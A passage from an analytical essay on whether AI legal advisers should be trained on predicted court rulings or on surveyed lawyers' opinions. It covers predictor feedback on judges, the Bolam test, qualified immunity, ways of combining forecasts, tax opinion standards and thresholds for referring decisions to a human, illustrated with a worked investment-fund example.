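| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 75% | 82% |

GPT-5 did much worse on older decisions, while Gemini's decline was small enough to be due to chance. Common errors included naming only one of several overruled cases, or a case that the opinion merely mentioned. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the test includes only decisions in which a majority openly overruled a precedent. Courts often narrow an old case until it has little effect, and a developer who searches only for open overrulings will miss those changes.

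Amended statutes cause a different problem, because the old version may still apply to earlier events. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and asked which provisions governed the case and in which version. The score divides the number of correct provisions by the number that either the model or the court selected. If the court applied three old provisions and the model picked two of them but chose the new version of the third, the score is 2/3.

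In their reasoning modes, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most of the errors came from applying the new code to events that the old law governed. The models had the relevant knowledge. When Huang and colleagues tested them on it, the models correctly identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered over 80% of questions about the transition rules.

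A mild hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at its highest setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from below 0.15 to about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, to about 0.11. Developers have since released stronger models, but greater general ability may not solve the problem, because more reasoning did not reliably help in this test. Developers of AI advisers should state the date of the conduct in every prompt and supply the version of the rule that applied on that date.

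### Do lawyers or courts move first?

If lawyers usually change their minds before courts do, a developer could use a shift in the opinion share as an early warning. In the swaps litigation, the courts led on one question and the critics on another. The Lords moved first on the validity of swaps, and everyone who had thought the contracts lawful had to follow. Critics were far ahead of the courts on the old rule about mistakes of law. *The Abrogation of the Rule Against Recovery in Mistake of Law* (1998) describes growing attacks on the rule across the Commonwealth. New Zealand had abolished it by statute in 1958, and courts in Canada, Australia, South Africa and Scotland had since dropped it too. A survey of English lawyers in 1997 would probably have found wide agreement that the rule was bad but still the law.

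The order therefore depends on the question a developer asks. Lawyers' descriptions of current law should change soon after a ruling and seldom much before, but their views on what the law ought to be can change decades earlier, and a court may never adopt them. A developer who wants early warning could ask the same panel both questions every year. A widening gap between the answers would suggest that a precedent is becoming vulnerable, although two episodes from one lawsuit can't show how reliable that signal is.

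The UK Supreme Court faced the same issue of timing in 2020, when it reconsidered how the time limit works after *Kleinwort Benson*. A majority held that the time limit can start running once a payer could reasonably have discovered a worthwhile claim, even if no court has settled the point. Informed opinion can therefore have legal consequences before a court confirms it.

Opinion labels are also quicker to replace than rulings. After a new appeals decision, a developer can survey lawyers again within weeks, but has to wait for district courts to apply the decision before collecting new rulings. The lawyers' first answers may be poor because nobody yet knows how judges will read the new rule. Answers from before the decision still accurately record what lawyers thought at the time, if the developer has kept the dates.

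### Judges who follow the predictor

A model trained on rulings may itself change the law if judges use it. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, consider what would happen if every judge had to follow the same predictor. Its accuracy would rise to 100%, even if some of the rulings it learned from were wrong. People would also tend to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one.

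A predictor could keep the law from changing even if only some judges followed it. Suppose it predicts breach whenever courts have recently found breach in more than half of similar cases. A fifth of judges always adopt its answer. The rest decide independently, and 60% of them would find breach. Courts then find breach in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, of cases. Years later, only 40% of the independent judges would find breach. Courts still find it in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%, of cases, so a retrained predictor gives the same answer. It will switch only when fewer than 37.5% of the independent judges would find breach. If more than half of all judges follow the predictor, it will never switch, whatever the rest think.

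Bex and Prakken doubt that it would help if judges treated the output as advice. A program's good overall record doesn't show that other judges would decide a particular case the same way, because a judge always knows more about the case than the predicted outcome. They compare this to guessing a man's nationality from the name Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, 80% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that he is Italian, until you learn that his surname is Dutch. Judges may also feel pressure to accept the predicted answer and think less hard about the case. Stiglitz reports that Chief Justice Roberts raised a similar concern in March 2026, saying that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

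Bex and Prakken see more value in an explanation that uses legally relevant factors, because a judge can assess those reasons without relying on the prediction. They would also have no objection in principle to judges always following an algorithm, if research showed that judges would then make fewer mistakes and if the legal system's main aim was to reduce errors overall. A bank reasons this way when it grants loans by category of customer. But most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and a judge who ignored the details of a case would probably break the rules of procedure.

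Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, objects to a legal system run by prediction, even if the predictions were perfect. People value predictable law partly because it lets them plan, and perfect predictions would serve that purpose very well. They also value it because it protects them against arbitrary power, but that protection requires rules that citizens can understand and challenge. If nobody could inspect the algorithm, citizens could learn what the government would do but would have no rules they could understand or challenge.

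These objections are strongest against predictors used in court. If an AI adviser only helps firms decide what to do, its developer can avoid much of the feedback by training it on rulings from judges who had not seen a prediction. This requires courts to record when judges consult a predictor.

### Cases that never reach a judge

Predictions can also change the law by keeping disputes out of court. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the parties go to trial only if their estimates of the client's chances differ by more than 30 percentage points. If both trust the same predictor and give it the same facts, their estimates will match, so they will settle, even when the predicted chance is 50% and the court has never answered the question.

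Stiglitz worries that this would deprive courts of the cases they need to update old rules. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, had doubted that most justices were ready to overturn the precedent allowing segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's record would probably have predicted that Marshall would lose. Less famous cases may matter even more in total, because courts mostly adapt the law by distinguishing one set of facts from another.

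The best reply to this worry is that Marshall went ahead despite his doubts. The plaintiffs wanted to change a rule for millions of people, which is the kind of goal that the calculation about a $100,000 claim leaves out. Some parties will also keep disagreeing because one side knows facts it hasn't shared with the other. Stiglitz accepts that predictions would slow legal change but not stop it. The slowdown may also partly correct itself, because with fewer new rulings to learn from, predictors would get worse, parties would disagree more, and more disputes would go to trial. Stiglitz doesn't assume that the resulting balance would be healthy.

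Courts can influence this balance by controlling the information available to predictors. Some US appeals courts name the judges who will hear a case about two months in advance, and others wait until the morning of the argument. Courts can also issue unsigned opinions or withhold dissents from publication, as several European countries do. Stiglitz favours changes in timing because they interfere least with how judges work. Naming the judges later would have little effect on a model that already averages over all of a court's judges, and unsigned opinions would make it harder for the public to hold judges to account.

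### One ruling that moves every agent

Courts also influence AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could redirect every law-following agent. This worry is most serious if the agents simply obey the latest decision. If they instead estimate how courts in general would rule, one decision has little effect. For example, if courts have found breach in 80 of 100 cases, a new ruling for the firm lowers the rate to 80 of 101, or about 79%.

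Averaging doesn't help near a cut-off. If every agent refuses to act when the rate is above 50%, and courts have found breach in 50 of 99 cases, one more ruling in a firm's favour lowers the rate to exactly 50%, and all the agents stop refusing at once. Human advisers would react to the same ruling at different times and in different ways, so courts would see a mixture of conduct and could correct a mistake before everyone had adopted it. Developers can reduce this sudden change by making agents gradually more cautious as the rate rises, for example by adding a warning at 30% and asking for human approval at 40%.

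Using random panels of district judges, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would also help. Congress already requires three-judge courts for certain election cases. If one judge in ten would adopt an eccentric reading of a rule, a majority of three independently chosen judges would do so only 2.8% of the time. A panel requires three times as much judicial work, and the improvement would be smaller if its members influenced each other.

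Every agent should adjust to an appeals court's ruling, just as every lawyer in the region should. The danger is that agents then never give the court a reason to reconsider. But an agent can follow a precedent in its own conduct and still help a client ask a court to overrule it. The parents in *Brown* did not have to break the segregation laws to challenge them. An AI adviser that won't recommend a fund under today's rule can still help the investment firm argue in court for a different rule.

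## When does each target fit, and can they be combined?

Lawyers' views are usually only evidence of how a court will rule. Under some legal tests, though, the court has to decide whether qualified people disagree, so the spread of opinion is one of the facts of the case. A developer can't predict those rulings well without estimating the spread.

### Winning with a minority opinion

In April 2012 Neil McCulloch, a 39-year-old patient in a Scottish hospital, may have had inflammation around the heart. He told a cardiologist that he had no chest pain, and she did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He died four days later, and his family sued the health board. One of their experts said that doctors usually prescribe these drugs even to patients without pain, because they reduce the fluid around the heart. The board's expert saw no benefit in them for a patient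 without pain, and saw some risk because McCulloch had stomach problems. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical, and the family lost.

In *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023), the UK Supreme Court applied the Bolam test, named after a 1957 English case, and dismissed the appeal. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The judge may not simply prefer one expert to another.

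If 60% of cardiologists would have prescribed the drug and 40% would not, the probability of a negligence ruling against a doctor who did not prescribe it is therefore close to 0, not 0.6. The probability stays low as the 40% shrinks, until those who support the doctor no longer count as a responsible body. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the English Court of Appeal accepted the practice of only about eleven spinal specialists, out of more than a thousand surgeons in the wider fields. A survey can easily miss such a small group. If one doctor in twenty accepts a practice, a random panel of ten will include none of them 60% of the time.

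In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may in rare cases reject a body of expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. To predict these rulings, a developer needs to know the experts' reasons as well as how many experts hold each view.

The test also doesn't cover whether a doctor told the patient enough about the risks of a treatment and its reasonable alternatives. UK courts have decided that for themselves since 2015, because patients have a right to choose which risks to run. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *McCulloch* (2023) gives the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six, she doesn't have to mention them. But she must explain all four reasonable ones, even if most doctors would describe only their favourite.

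An English judge took a similar approach to investment advice in *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), and did not let the profession's own practice decide what an adviser must tell a client about risk. So even where courts apply the Bolam test, a survey of financial advisers would be a poor guide to whether a link is adequate disclosure. The survey would be more useful for predicting whether a court would find the choice of fund careless.

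### Disagreement among judges as a defence

In the United States, officials who violate someone's rights usually owe no damages unless the right was "clearly established". The US Supreme Court said in *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011) that existing precedent must have put the question "beyond debate". Without a controlling decision, the person suing needs a robust consensus of persuasive decisions. Al-Kidd had sued a former attorney general over a policy of detaining terrorism suspects as witnesses. An appeals court allowed the claim, partly because a district judge had criticised the policy in a footnote. The Supreme Court held that the footnote fell far short of clearly establishing the right.

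Disagreement among judges helps officials avoid damages. In *Wilson v. Layne* (Rehnquist, 1999), the Supreme Court held that police had acted unconstitutionally by bringing journalists into a private home but owed no damages because the law had been unsettled. The court thought it unfair to make officers pay for picking the losing side of a question that divided judges. A developer needs two labels from such a case, one for whether the conduct was unlawful and one for whether the law was clear.

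Judges also disagree about whether the law is clear. Perry (2026), in *Disqualifying the "Clearly Established" Test*, describes a man in Texas who was threatening to kill himself and had poured petrol over himself. An officer warned the others that a taser would set him on fire. Two officers fired their tasers anyway, and he died of his burns. The appeals court found no clearly established right against using tasers in this situation. Three of its judges dissented when it refused to rehear the case, and three Supreme Court justices later dissented too, because they thought the violation was clear.

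Perry concludes that the test is unworkable. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes partly because it found ambiguity too hard to identify, and Perry argues that clarity is just as hard. If so, a developer who knows exactly how opinion splits may still predict immunity rulings badly. But Perry's examples are disputes in which judges dissented, so they can't show how often judges disagree about clarity in easier cases.

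Whether the law is clearly established depends mostly on published decisions rather than opinions in general. SCOTUSblog's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026) reports a 6–3 ruling for an officer who had used a routine wristlock on a protester after a warning. The lower court had not identified an earlier case that held such conduct unconstitutional. A survey in which every lawyer condemned the wristlock would not have supplied such a case. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has left open whether a consensus among other courts can clearly establish the law by itself.

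Federal courts apply a similar rule when a prisoner challenges a state conviction. They can grant relief only if the state court "blundered so badly that every fairminded jurist would disagree" with its decision, a standard quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS January orders reverse decision granting new homicide trial* (2026). The US Supreme Court's *Klein v. Martin* (2026) acknowledges that federal judges must sometimes deny relief in cases they would have analysed differently.

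A survey is useless if "every" is taken literally. If 5% of lawyers side with the state court, a panel of ten will include at least one of them 40% of the time, and a panel of fifty will 92% of the time. The result would depend on how many people the developer asked, and one careless answer could decide it. As with Bolitho, the judges have to assess whether the minority's view is fair-minded.

| Legal question | Opinions that matter | Likely result of a 60–40 split against the conduct or decision |
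|---|---|---|
| Did the investment firm breach its fiduciary duty? | The judge's own | Either side may win |
| Was a doctor's treatment negligent in the UK? | Doctors' | The doctor wins if the 40% have logical reasons |
| Does a US official owe damages? | Judges', in published decisions | The official wins |
| Should a federal court overturn a state conviction? | Fair-minded jurists' | The conviction stands |

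In the last three rows, a developer can use a predicted opinion share as an input to the model that predicts rulings. This partly merges the two targets, but the outputs should stay separate, because the same legal position can have an opinion share of 0.6 and a ruling probability near 0.

### Do language models judge reasonableness as people do?

Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would have done. In a US negligence trial, a jury often decides this, so the opinions of ordinary people may predict the verdict better than those of lawyers. Language models could help predict it if their judgments resembled a jury's.

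O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models judged whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Both groups' judgments depended much more on how common the precaution was than on its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Other studies found both similarities and differences between people and models, which sometimes varied from model to model.

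A tendency shared by a model and people is only weak evidence that the model can predict rulings. The model could give custom as much weight as people do and still call conduct negligent in 70% of cases, when people would do so in only 40% of the same cases. Jurors also discuss the case before they vote, which may change their judgments. A developer who wants ruling probabilities would have to compare the model's figures with real verdicts.

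Human judgments may also be the wrong standard for an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a proposal under which an AI system acts unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose human advisers serve 20% of clients and harm 6 in 1,000, one AI adviser serves 10% and harms 4 in 1,000, and other AI advisers serve 70% and harm 2 in 1,000. The combined rate is 3 in 1,000, so the AI adviser that harms 4 fails the test even though it is safer than the human advisers. If courts adopted such a rule, they would need injury statistics, and rulings about human advisers would be misleading labels.

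### Combining forecasts with past rulings

Suppose the firm replaces its link with a pop-up window that clients can close without reading. Only four courts have ruled on comparable pop-ups, and one found a breach. An estimate of 0.25 from four rulings is very uncertain, so the developer also asks lawyers to forecast the probability that a court would find a breach. Their average forecast is 0.55.

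A simple way to combine the two is to treat the forecasts as a number of imaginary past rulings. Let b be the number of breach findings among n real rulings, f the average forecast, and w the number of rulings the forecasts are worth. The combined estimate is

(b + w f) / (n + w)

If one of four real rulings found a breach, and forecasts that put the chance of a breach at 0.55 count as eight more rulings, the estimate is (1 + 8 × 0.55) / 12, or 0.45. With forty real rulings and ten breach findings, it would be (10 + 4.4) / 48, or 0.30. The breach rate in the real rulings is 25% both times, but the forecasts' share of the weight falls from two thirds to one sixth.

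This is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes the developer's uncertainty about the court's true breach rate. The distribution starts with the values 4.4 for breach and 3.6 for no breach, and each real ruling adds 1 to the matching value. Its standard deviation is 0.14 with four rulings and 0.07 with forty, so a system can be more cautious when there are few rulings.

Only forecasts belong in this formula, because both parts have to estimate the same quantity. Suppose 90% of lawyers think the pop-up is a breach, but they know the courts have been lenient and put the probability of a breach ruling at only 0.3. With four rulings, the correct calculation gives (1 + 2.4) / 12, or 0.28. Using the opinion share instead gives 0.68. Surveying another thousand lawyers wouldn't fix this error, because it would only make the estimate of the opinion share more precise.

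A developer can still turn the share of lawyers who hold an opinion into a forecast. If courts found a breach in 70% of earlier cases where about 60% of lawyers thought there was one, the developer can use 0.7 as the forecast for a new case with the same split. This works only while the relationship between lawyers' opinions and rulings holds, so a conversion learned from fiduciary cases would fail for the medical cases above.

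The developer can also use resolved cases to decide how much weight to give the forecasts. For each old question, the developer collects the forecasts lawyers made before the ruling, along with the comparable rulings that existed at the time. The developer calculates the estimate for many values of w and keeps the value with the lowest average Brier score.

| Weight of the forecasts (w) | Estimate with 1 breach in 4 rulings | Estimate with 10 breaches in 40 rulings |
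|---|---|---|
| 2 rulings | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 8 rulings | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 40 rulings | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The choice between w = 2 and w = 8 matters most when rulings are scarce, but choosing between them takes a lot of data. If the true probability is 0.45, using 0.35 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, and detecting a difference that small would take nearly 800 resolved questions. With forty rulings, the expected loss from using 2 instead of 8 is only about 0.001, so a rough value is good enough. A developer with few resolved cases should report the range from 0.35 to 0.52, since w is uncertain.

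The most serious objection to the formula is that it counts the rulings twice, because the lawyers have usually read them already. If lawyers who had not seen the four rulings would forecast 0.65, the correct estimate is (1 + 5.2) / 12, or 0.52. Lawyers who have seen them may already answer 0.52, and adding the rulings again lowers the estimate to 0.43. The developer could ask lawyers from another region who don't know the rulings, but they may also know less about the court. Fitting w on forecasts from equally well-informed lawyers reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

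The formula's estimate also doesn't show whether its inputs disagree. The estimate is the same when the forecasts and the breach rate in rulings are both 0.45 as when the forecasts are 0.55 and the breach rate is 0.25. The system should therefore report both inputs along with the estimate.

### How tax lawyers grade their advice

US tax practice already connects the strength of a legal position to what a person may do. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due normally owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The Treasury's regulations on this penalty define several levels of legal support for a position, which the Internal Revenue Code ties to different consequences.

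| Grade | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | A greater than 50% likelihood that the position will be upheld | Return preparers must reasonably believe that a tax shelter position meets this grade to avoid a penalty of their own |
| Substantial authority | The weight of supporting authorities is substantial compared with the weight of opposing ones | Outside tax shelters, the taxpayer avoids the penalty without special disclosure |
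| Reasonable basis | Significantly stronger than "not frivolous", and more than merely arguable | Outside tax shelters, the taxpayer avoids the penalty by disclosing the position |

Only "more likely than not" has an official percentage. Tax lawyers often put "substantial authority" at about 40% and "reasonable basis" at about 20%, but those figures aren't in the regulations. Two opposite positions can both have substantial authority, so the standard is a judgment about the sources and only loosely a probability.

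Two other rules in the regulations bear on the choice of training target. First, the chance that a return won't be audited doesn't affect these grades, so they don't measure the bad man's risk. Second, a tax professional's opinion is not itself an authority, although the cases and statutes behind it may be. A position therefore doesn't have substantial authority just because nine of ten tax lawyers support it.

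The disclosure rule is the useful part of this system for an AI adviser. A weaker position is sometimes acceptable if the person taking it discloses it, but disclosure doesn't help a position that falls below "reasonable basis". The system's weakness is that the client often pays the lawyer who assigns the grade. Lawyers in the survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues were overconfident about their own cases, and a fee for a favourable opinion gives lawyers another reason to be overconfident. A developer could check whether courts uphold more than half of the positions that lawyers rated "more likely than not", but most of those positions never reach a court.

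### When should a system ask a person?

An agent that never consulted a lawyer would make avoidable mistakes, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that consulting one on every legal question would make an agent far less efficient. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measures this trade-off in legal research. Each question gives the model a passage from a US court opinion that cites another case, and the model has to choose which of several holdings the case is cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these".

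Six general language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no correct one. Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was the most cautious system and chose one in 30%. But Jev also declined to choose in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for every general model.

Demir then accepted an answer from the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model agreed with it, and sent the other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is k times as costly as an unnecessary review, the total costs are

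18.4k + 3.0 without the check, and 9.4k + 12.7 with it

The check is worthwhile if k is above about 1.1. When k is 5, the check lowers the cost from 95.0 to 59.7. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and suggests that each lawyer or firm choose its own.

The same reasoning gives a cut-off for an AI adviser. Suppose p is the probability of a breach ruling, and a breach is k times as bad as needlessly referring a lawful recommendation to a person. Acting has an expected cost of kp, and referring has an expected cost of 1 − p. The adviser should act only if

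p < 1 / (1 + k)

The cut-off is 0.25 when k is 3 and 0.10 when k is 9. Kolt and colleagues would call it a probabilistic specification rather than a formal guarantee of compliance. Treating every referral as an equal burden is a simplification, because a person who has to review hundreds of recommendations a day will review them badly.

A developer should not copy Demir's check by requiring the ruling model and the opinion model to agree. Demir compared two models on the same question, so a mismatch meant that at least one was wrong. The ruling and opinion models estimate different things, so a ruling probability of 0.8 and an opinion share of 0.6 can both be correct.

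### Deciding on the fund recommendation

The AI adviser has four options. The table's figures are invented, and the ruling probabilities for the firm's own fund come from the earlier disclosure example. The system counts a $200 cost whenever a court would find a breach, even if nobody sues.

| Option | Ruling probability | Opinion share for breach | Firm's income | Expected cost of breach | Net result |
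|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fund, commission hidden | 0.98 | 0.99 | $40 | $196 | −$156 |
| Own fund, commission in a link | 0.80 | 0.60 | $40 | $160 | −$120 |
| Own fund, commission on the first page | 0.20 | 0.25 | $30 | $40 | −$10 |
| Cheaper fund from another firm | 0.02 | 0.02 | $10 | $4 | $6 |

The cheaper fund is the best option. A court's ruling determines whether the firm has to compensate the client, so the opinion share doesn't affect the expected cost. If the system used 0.60 for the link instead of 0.80, it would underestimate the cost by $40.

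The best objection to this use of the ruling probability is that it permits a breach of duty whenever the breach is profitable enough. If the commission were $500, the link would show a profit of $340, and the adviser would recommend it even though it is probably a breach. The adviser would also be weighing the firm's income against the client's rights, which a fiduciary may not do. Expected cost therefore cannot be the only rule. The adviser should first exclude every option whose ruling probability is above the cut-off, however profitable it is. A cut-off of 0.25 excludes the hidden commission and the link. The adviser should then choose the remaining option that is worth most to the client after subtracting the expected cost of a breach. Kolt and colleagues similarly treat compliance with the law as a minimum standard for good conduct.

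The opinion share governs what the adviser does about doubt. For options that pass the cut-off, a firm might adopt rules like these.

| Lawyers who find a breach | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Makes the recommendation |
| 10% to 30% | Makes it and discloses the doubt |
| 30% to 70% | Asks a human before making it |
| Over 70% | Abstains |

The adviser can recommend the cheaper fund without comment. If the client asks for the firm's own fund, the adviser may recommend it but must disclose the commission on the first page and say that some lawyers would still object. If most lawyers see a breach that courts rarely find, the courts may be excusing something the rule forbids, so the adviser abstains. The bands require an accurate opinion share, and a share of 0.25 from only ten lawyers could belong in almost any band except the last.

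The adviser needs more than the ruling probability, because a figure of 0.20 doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the facts or the rule. If the risk comes from disputes over whether the client read the first page, the adviser can reduce it by asking her to confirm in her own words what the firm earns, but if lawyers disagree about the rule, the firm needs a lawyer. Where no court will ever rule, the opinion share may be the only number the adviser has.

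The strongest objection to using the opinion share this way is that it gives a minority too much influence. Lawyers can find an argument against almost anything, so the adviser might attach a warning to every recommendation. In *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court similarly cited the risk of bombarding patients with information as a reason for its decision. Clients who don't open a link about commissions are unlikely to read a paragraph about divided legal opinion. It would be better to tell the client about the commission and report the legal doubt to the firm's compliance staff, who can change the disclosure.

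Abstaining can harm the client too. Without a recommendation, she may leave her savings in an account that pays almost nothing, and no lawyer in the survey was asked whether that was in her interest. A firm could also skew the bands in its favor by filling the panel with lawyers who usually defend investment firms, so someone who doesn't earn the commission should choose the panel.
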